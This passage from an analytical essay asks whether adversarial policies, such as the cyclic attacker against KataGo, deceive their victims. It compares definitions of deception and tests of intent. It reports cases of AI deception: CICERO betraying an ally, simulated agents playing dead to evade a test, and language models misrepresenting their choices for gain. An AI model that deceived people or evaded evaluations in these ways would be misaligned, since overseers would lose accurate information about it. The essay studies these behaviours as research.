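The paper's own remedy lets the victim defend itself without deeper reasoning. The victim checks whether its own earnings and the opponent's behaviour look typical of any opponent it knows how to model. If they don't, it stops trusting its beliefs and falls back on a defensive policy, such as refusing every further offer. In one setting, this cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent. But when Alon and colleagues made the check too strict, the receiver also stopped dealing with senders that really were random.

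### Being hard to predict

Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, reward an agent for being hard to model. After each episode, a small decision tree learns from some of the agent's moves and tries to predict others. Its accuracy *A* then lowers the agent's final reward:

$$R = \big[(1-\lambda)R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(1-2A)\big](H - T)$$

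Here $R_{\text{task}}$ records success or failure, λ is the weight on unpredictability, *H* is the maximum episode length and *T* is the step at which the episode ended.

The experiments used two games. In the first, an agent crosses a grid world to reach a goal while an opponent drops obstacles in its way. Of nine agents trained with different values of λ, the one with λ at about 0.8 best balanced success and unpredictability. In the second, a "minnow" must cross an arena without being caught by a "shark" that moves at the same speed. Four versions of the minnow played 300 test episodes at each stage of training, and the version with λ = 0.5 did best. It swims briefly towards the shark and then weaves past it, which the researchers compare to baiting.

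The researchers added enough noise to an ordinary minnow to match the randomness of the λ = 0.5 minnow. The noisy minnow was still easier to predict, so the agents were not just moving at random.

An agent can be hard to predict without causing a false belief. The shark in these tests always steers towards the minnow's current position, so it has no expectation for the minnow to falsify, and the minnow baits it by leading it around. The grid opponent is a better candidate for being deceived because it places some obstacles according to the agent's recent directions, but it also follows a fixed rule. Neither agent pretends to be weak, and the predictor they learned to defeat is a shallow tree that never takes part in the game.

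Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, distinguish hiding the truth from showing something false. Shymanski and colleagues train agents to hide the truth, whereas a pool shark shows something false. Liu and colleagues also describe a test from earlier work on path planning, in which a step is deceptive if, after it, the observer considers the agent's real goal no more probable than some other goal. This test counts an undecided observer as deceived, which may suit someone guarding a secret destination but is too loose for deciding whether an attacker has misled its victim.

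### A strong hand that checks

The clearest case of misleading a sound reasoner needs only a few cards. Suppose that a player has a strong hand half the time. With a weak hand they always check, meaning that they decline to bet. With a strong hand they check one time in three and otherwise bet. The opponent knows these frequencies but can't see the cards. After a check,

$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{check}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 \times 1} = \frac14$$

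If the hand is actually strong, the check has lowered the probability of a strong hand from 1/2 to 1/4. By Skyrms's measure, that is $\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/2} = -1$, or one bit of misinformation.

Yet the opponent has made no mistake. In twelve typical hands, the player checks all six weak hands and two of the six strong ones. Two of the eight checks therefore come from strong hands, as the opponent's estimate implies. The opponent also learns from the player's bets, because a bet always means a strong hand. On average, the player's actions give the opponent about 0.46 bits of information per hand.

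Now add payoffs. Suppose that after a check the opponent can bet, winning 1 from a weak hand and losing 2 to a strong one. With no information about the hand, betting would lose half a unit on average. After a check it gains a quarter:

$$\tfrac34 \times 1 - \tfrac14 \times 2 = \tfrac14$$

So the opponent is right to bet after every check. Over the twelve hands, they win 6 units and lose 4. The whole loss comes from the two strong hands that the player hid by checking. However clearly the opponent reasoned, they could have avoided it only by giving up the profit on the other six hands.

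This player is deceptive under some definitions but not others. Under Skyrms's conditions, the strong player's check is deceptive because it misinforms the opponent and leads them to a losing bet. It is also deceptive under Sobel's definition, because the player could have bet and revealed the truth. But Ahmadi and colleagues call a fixed mixture that the opponent knows non-deceptive. They judge the policy as a whole, while Skyrms and Sobel judge the single check. Both verdicts are reasonable, because the opponent is misled on two hands out of twelve but their estimates are right on average.

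### The Go attacker has nothing in reserve

To a spectator who knows how the game will end, the cyclic attacker's poor opening looks like a hustle.

The attacker isn't hiding any strength, because it really does play like a novice. It also doesn't start playing better when it captures the ring, because it still loses to people who see the threat. A strong human who copies the method, such as Kellin Pelrine, does have strength to hide and so comes closer to hustling.

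Neither Pelrine nor the attacker seems to deceive KataGo by appearing weak. KataGo's search models every opponent as KataGo, and nobody has shown that KataGo estimates its opponent's strength. The bad opening may still help the attacker by leaving KataGo strong in areas that it then neglects, but KataGo might neglect them in the same way if a strong player had reached the position by accident.

Researchers could test whether feigned weakness affects KataGo by giving it the same board position twice, reached once through weak moves and once through sensible ones. If KataGo chose the same replies and gave the same estimates both times, the opponent's apparent weakness would affect it only through the stones on the board.

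KataGo's estimates are also less accurate than the card player's. The outcome that the card player gives a one-in-four chance after each check does happen about one time in four. Against this attacker, KataGo nearly always loses after estimating its chance of winning at 99 percent.

### Sound and faulty reasoners

These cases suggest that one can distinguish misleading a sound reasoner from exploiting a faulty one by asking whether revealing a hidden fact would correct the error. A sound reasoner goes wrong when it can't observe some fact and what it can observe points the wrong way, so showing the opponent the cards would correct the error. A faulty reasoner goes wrong even though its observations settle the question. KataGo receives the whole board as input, so one could only tell it the conclusion it failed to reach.

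One can also ask how the best possible reasoner would have done with the same observations.

| Victim | What it can't observe | Could a better reasoner have avoided the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Card player facing a check | The hand | No |
| Column player facing a deceptive row player | The payoff table | Yes, by reasoning one level deeper |
| ERM facing alternation | The shark's next move | Yes, by noticing the order of play |
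| KataGo facing a ring | Nothing | Yes, by reading the board correctly |

The column player is a mixed case. The payoff table is hidden from it and it applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it wrongly assumes that row players never disguise what they know. The equivalent in the card game would be an opponent who thinks that players always bet strong hands. After a check, that opponent would put the probability of a strong hand at zero, and would be wrong whenever the player had one.

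The column player resembles someone misled by a check under the hidden-fact test, and showing it the payoff table would correct its error. Under the better-reasoner test, it resembles KataGo, because it could have avoided its entire loss. So the two tests can give different results, and neither is enough on its own to establish whether a victim was deceived.

The hidden-fact test seems to fit better with how people use the word "deceive". A swindler deceives a gullible investor even if a warier person would have seen through the scheme. The investor's credulity explains why the lie worked, but the swindler supplied false evidence about something the investor couldn't see. By this test, the row player deceives the column player. It is harder to argue that the Go attacker deceives KataGo, because the argument has to rest entirely on a fault in how KataGo evaluates a fully visible board.

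## What can be attributed to the attacking policy

Saying that the cyclic attacker tricked KataGo may mean only that its moves led KataGo to make a false estimate, or it may mean that the attacker set out to cause the mistake. These claims need very different evidence, and two other claims fall between them in strength.

| Claim about the attacker | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Its behaviour misleads the victim | The victim's estimate becomes less accurate because of what the attacker does |
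| Training kept the behaviour because it misleads | The behaviour fails to develop when misleading the victim no longer helps the attacker to win |
| It represents the victim's error | Something inside the attacker tracks what the victim wrongly estimates, separately from what is true, and affects the attacker's moves |
| It intends the error | The attacker would behave differently if the error were going to happen anyway |

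The one-stone comparison is good evidence that the ring in the cyclic attack misleads KataGo, and the repeated retraining makes it likely that training kept the rings partly for that reason. Neither result shows what happens inside the attacker. A predatory firefly misleads males with its flash, and selection kept the flash for that reason, but the firefly presumably represents nothing about what the male expects. Conversely, a person can intend to mislead with a newly invented trick that no earlier success has reinforced.

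### How the attacker predicts KataGo's replies

The Go attacker is a better candidate than the firefly for representing its victim's error, because its search contains a model of KataGo. In the search that Wang and colleagues used for training, called A-MCTS-S, the attacker draws each of KataGo's replies at random from KataGo's own policy head:

$$c \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here *x* is a position in the search tree where KataGo is to move, $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the policy head's probability for each move, and *c* is the position that follows. At its own turns, the attacker's search weighs value against exploration by the same formula as KataGo's, except that each position counts towards the totals and averages with a weight:

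$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if KataGo is to move at } x \text{ and the game is not over} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The search uses the attacker's value head, not KataGo's, and only for positions where the attacker is to move.

A-MCTS-S simulates a KataGo that doesn't search, so it underestimates one that does. A more accurate version, A-MCTS-R, runs a fresh search with KataGo's network every time the attacker's own search reaches one of KataGo's turns. This takes a lot of computation. If the attacker examines 600 positions per move and gives the simulated KataGo 100 visits each time, A-MCTS-R needs about 60,000 extra visits per move.

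The attacker lost some games because it used the model of KataGo that takes less compute. A Go expert on the team examined ten losses, and in four of them the attacker could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let KataGo save it. In some of these positions, the attacker's search had wrongly predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended, so delaying the capture appeared safe.

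Wang and colleagues then looked at 50 games against KataGo at a million visits per move. The attacker lost nine, and in five of those it had trapped a ring before a blunder let KataGo break out. They reran the attacker's search with A-MCTS-R from its last winning position in each of those five games. With enough simulated visits, the attacker avoided the blunder in all five. Two positions needed only 10 visits, and the others needed 100, 10,000 and 100,000. The attacker had blundered because its model of KataGo underestimated how well KataGo could read the position.

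The attack sometimes succeeds even when the attacker's search simulates the wrong opponent. An attacker that simulated KataGo won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong Go programs.

### Does predicting a move mean representing an error?

A-MCTS-S gives little support to the argument that an attacker that counts on KataGo to leave a ring undefended must in some sense represent KataGo as rating the ring safe. The search uses only KataGo's next move, and would work equally well if KataGo played that move for a different reason. This happens in the seki attack, where KataGo's modified program forces the losing move.

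The argument is stronger for A-MCTS-R because its simulated search uses KataGo's value head, so the false estimate occurs inside the attacker's computation. Some philosophers think that people understand each other in a similar way, by using their own minds to simulate someone else's. But the attacker's search takes only the chosen move from the simulation. It never compares KataGo's estimate with the attacker's own, so nothing marks the estimate as an error. The attacker also trained with A-MCTS-S, so its search had no access to KataGo's estimates during training.

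The attacker's network may nevertheless have learned more than its search requires. Wang and colleagues built it on KataGo's design, which includes extra outputs used only to speed up training. One of these predicts the opponent's next move. A network that learns to predict KataGo's moves in many positions might also learn to track what KataGo overlooks. To check, researchers could try to read KataGo's win estimate from the attacker's activations in positions where KataGo is wrong and the attacker is right. They would then have to alter those activations and see whether the attacker's moves changed, because a network can carry information that it doesn't use.

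The attacker's estimates of its own chances are easier to check. In the 250 games against KataGo without search, the pass attacker predicted that it would win 98.6 percent of the time, and it won 98.8 percent. At its second-to-last move, just before KataGo passed, it predicted the score with a mean squared error of 3.18, so it was typically off by less than two points. KataGo's score predictions were off by more than 200 points. A sound opponent could still have won from that position, so the attacker's predictions were right only because KataGo was about to make a mistake.

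The attacker's value head can make an accurate forecast of this kind without representing KataGo's estimate. It learned from games in which similar positions nearly always led to a win, so it can predict a win from the position alone.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of research on deceptive AI, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent deceives only if it misleads another agent while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the truth. The pass attacker seems to come close to meeting this requirement, since it predicts the result correctly while KataGo gets it wrong. The cyclic attacker's case is less clear. Its estimates change more slowly than KataGo's and are less confident, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it may sometimes misjudge rings itself.

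### The robot attackers have no built-in model

The robot attackers of Gleave and colleagues each turn their current observations into a movement, without searching or being able to query a copy of the victim's network. Training made some movements more likely because they tended to come before a win. Wang and colleagues note that in these games an attacker can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions. Such an attacker doesn't need to predict how or why the victim will fall.

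This doesn't prove that the attacker's network contains no model, because networks can learn to predict things they weren't trained to predict. But nobody has established that the runner facing the collapsed blocker makes a false estimate of anything, so there may be no error for the blocker to represent or intend.

The formal definition of deception in *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, is meant to avoid attributing intentions, but the survey also lists strategic planning among the abilities a system needs in order to deceive. If planning is necessary, the blocker couldn't deceive the runner even if its posture caused a false belief, and fireflies probably couldn't deceive either.

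### Guaranteeing the outcome

Researchers can test whether an attacker intends an outcome, without looking inside it, by asking whether it would act differently if that outcome were guaranteed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The loss of the car is only a side effect, since he would still start the fire even if the car were certain to burn.

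For trained systems, they replace the agent's preferences with its observed behaviour. Let $\Gamma$ be a rule that gives the agent's policy for any version of a game. Let $M$ be the original game, and $M_o$ the same game after an experimenter has fixed outcome *o*. Slightly simplified, the agent intends *o* if

$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_o)$$

Ward and colleagues apply this test to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When experimenters later put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end. By that measure, the agent didn't intend to get the coin, even though it had learned to reach it reliably. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route when the coin moved, so it did intend to get it.

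An attacker could similarly produce false estimates reliably without intending to. For the pass attacker, we can partly settle the question of intent without an experiment. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path leads from its decision, through that outcome, to its payoff. Without search, KataGo chooses moves with its policy head alone, so its value head's estimate has no effect on who wins. The pass attacker therefore can't intend that false estimate, which is a side effect like the loss of Alice's car, but it might still intend for KataGo to pass.

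When KataGo does search, the ring causes the false estimate, which leads KataGo to leave the group undefended and lets the attacker win. The test requires the false estimate to occur whatever the attacker builds, so an experimenter could alter KataGo to rate every surrounded group as safe and act on that rating. The attacker would then no longer need a ring and could surround whichever group was easiest to capture. If it did, this would suggest that it normally builds rings to cause the false estimate. If it kept building rings, the false estimate would not be a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

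Which outcome the experimenter should guarantee depends on the definition of deception. The definition that Sahbane and colleagues restate requires only an intention to cause the victim's decision, so under that definition the experimenter would guarantee that KataGo leaves the group undefended.

The rerun positions already provide some evidence that the attacker intended to keep the ring trapped, a more modest aim than causing a false estimate. When the attacker's search predicted that KataGo wouldn't save the ring in any case, the attacker played elsewhere. When a more accurate simulation predicted an escape, it played to prevent one.

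A change in behaviour can also mislead the experimenter. Ward and colleagues describe asking GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. It did so, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But GPT-4 may instead have failed to identify what the instructions were for until the user mentioned it. Similarly, an altered KataGo might change the attacker's play just by being unfamiliar. A fair experiment would include an equally strange alteration unrelated to how KataGo judges surrounded groups.

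The attacker's network stops changing when training ends, although its search can still respond to an altered KataGo by simulating it. The finished pass attacker couldn't adapt to the ban on early passes, but new training against the defended KataGo produced the cyclic attacker. So $\Gamma$, which returns a policy for each version of the game, describes the training process better than it describes a finished attacker.

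Sahbane and colleagues tried a related intervention on training. In their war game, they removed the effect of the defender's move on the opponent's decision before training the defender, and it learned the honest policy instead of the deceptive one. Learning the deceptive policy therefore depended on being able to influence the opponent, but the result doesn't show how an already trained policy would respond to the same change.

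### A human with the same plan

Kellin Pelrine, who won 14 of 15 games using the attack by hand, is an example of an attacker who does represent the error. His plan, the same as in the attacking policy's games, was to lure the program into building a ring and then surround that ring. He had to make the capture certain before the program detected the danger, and he also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

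In a game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had reached a position by move 95 where KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring, which would complete the dangerous shape. Against Leela Zero, Pelrine passed up a safe connecting move to attempt the encirclement. Taking that risk makes most sense if he expected the program to misjudge the ring.

Pelrine knew that the ring was in danger and that the program would probably treat it as safe. This knowledge seems to transfer between opponents, since Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. The trained attacker won only 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero, even though Leela Zero used less search in those games. The comparison is imperfect because Pelrine is a much stronger Go player than the attacker and, unlike the attacker, didn't have to simulate the wrong program.

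If Pelrine and the attacker reach the same position by the same moves, KataGo's network evaluates it the same way, so Pelrine's knowledge doesn't make KataGo any more misled. But it does make it possible for him to intend to mislead. If KataGo can have beliefs, that is enough for two identical games to count differently under Carson's and Mahon's definitions. Because Pelrine knows the plan, he can also explain it and answer for it.

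### Who is the deceiver?

If the trained attacker deceives KataGo, the deceiver could be the policy, the training process or the researchers.

The researchers set out to find a weakness in KataGo without knowing what it would be, so they apparently did not intend to make it misjudge rings. As far as they know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. They were also open about it, and gave game records to KataGo's developer for retraining. By contrast, someone who runs the finished attacker today, knowing how it wins, uses it as a hunter uses a decoy. We would say that the hunter, not the decoy, deceives the ducks.

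The training process seems a poor candidate for the deceiver, although it is what adapts in Ward's test. Training shapes the policy as natural selection shapes fireflies, and biologists attribute the deception to the firefly, not to natural selection. Ward and colleagues warn that their behavioural test may ascribe intentions to anything that adapts, and that it suits systems better the more they resemble rational agents. It seems more sensible to treat training's success on the test as evidence of the test's limits than to conclude that training intends to deceive.

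If the policy's rings have the function of misleading KataGo, then the policy is deceptive in the functional sense, and training explains how it became so. The policy can be deceptive in this sense without knowing anything about KataGo's error, and calling it deceptive doesn't imply blame. The decoy is not a counterexample, because it gets its function from the hunter's intention, while no person intended the attacker to build rings.

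### Attributing too much or too little

People often attribute intentions to a system because its behaviour looks odd. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every sign made by another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

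Their chess example is closer to the Go attacks. A study of language models playing against a strong chess program counted unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, because such a move, if intentional, might have been meant to confuse the opponent. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model may just have played a bad move. The cyclic attacker's bad opening could likewise be mistaken for an attempt to confuse its victim.

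Their other complaints are weaker against the Go research. They object to anecdotes and missing controls, but the cyclic attacker has won hundreds of games, and the defended victims and one-stone changes serve as controls. This evidence supports claims about what misleads KataGo, but not the claim that the attacker knew what KataGo would get wrong.

In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues use game-playing systems as leading examples of learned deception. Their definition doesn't require intention, yet they describe AlphaStar as "secretly planning" one attack while pretending to make another. A record of troop movements can show that forces went to a location and didn't attack there, but not that AlphaStar planned this beforehand.

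There is better evidence of planning by CICERO, which Meta built to play the negotiation game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported to Germany once England was convinced. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't just have changed its mind, because it conspired with Germany before it made the promise to England. This order of events is evidence of a plan that a sequence of Go moves can't easily provide, though it doesn't prove that CICERO had an intention in every philosophical sense of the word.

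Failing to find an intention in the attacking policy also doesn't show that no deception occurred, because functional definitions of deception don't require one. Summerfield and colleagues propose requiring a privately accurate representation, but this is weaker than an intention, and they accept that a functionalist use of mental terms may be reasonable. Park and colleagues mention simulated agents that learned to play dead in a test meant to eliminate fast-replicating variants, which made the test's results misleading without the agents having to understand the test.

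Park and colleagues add that debates over definitions will be little comfort if AI systems spread false beliefs. This is a good reason to care about misleading behaviour that nobody intended, but it doesn't settle which behaviour counts as deception. The collapsed blocker defeats its runner whether or not we call it deception. The classification matters more when choosing a remedy, because correcting a victim's estimates won't help if the attacker wins by disrupting the victim's balance.

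Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, test for misleading behaviour without assuming intent. They cite the complaint about missing controls and design their experiment to include them. Each of 18 language models played simple two-player games in which it chose an action and sent the other player a message. In the standard version, the other player received the message before choosing. In another version, the other player had already chosen, so a false message could not influence that choice.

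All the models misrepresented their choices in at least some conditions, and they were generally more likely to do so when it could benefit them. A general tendency to say false things wouldn't explain that difference. But the difference doesn't establish an intention to deceive, because a model could have learned from human-written text when lying benefits the liar. Similarly, the cyclic attacker could have learned that rings lead to wins without representing what KataGo gets wrong about them.
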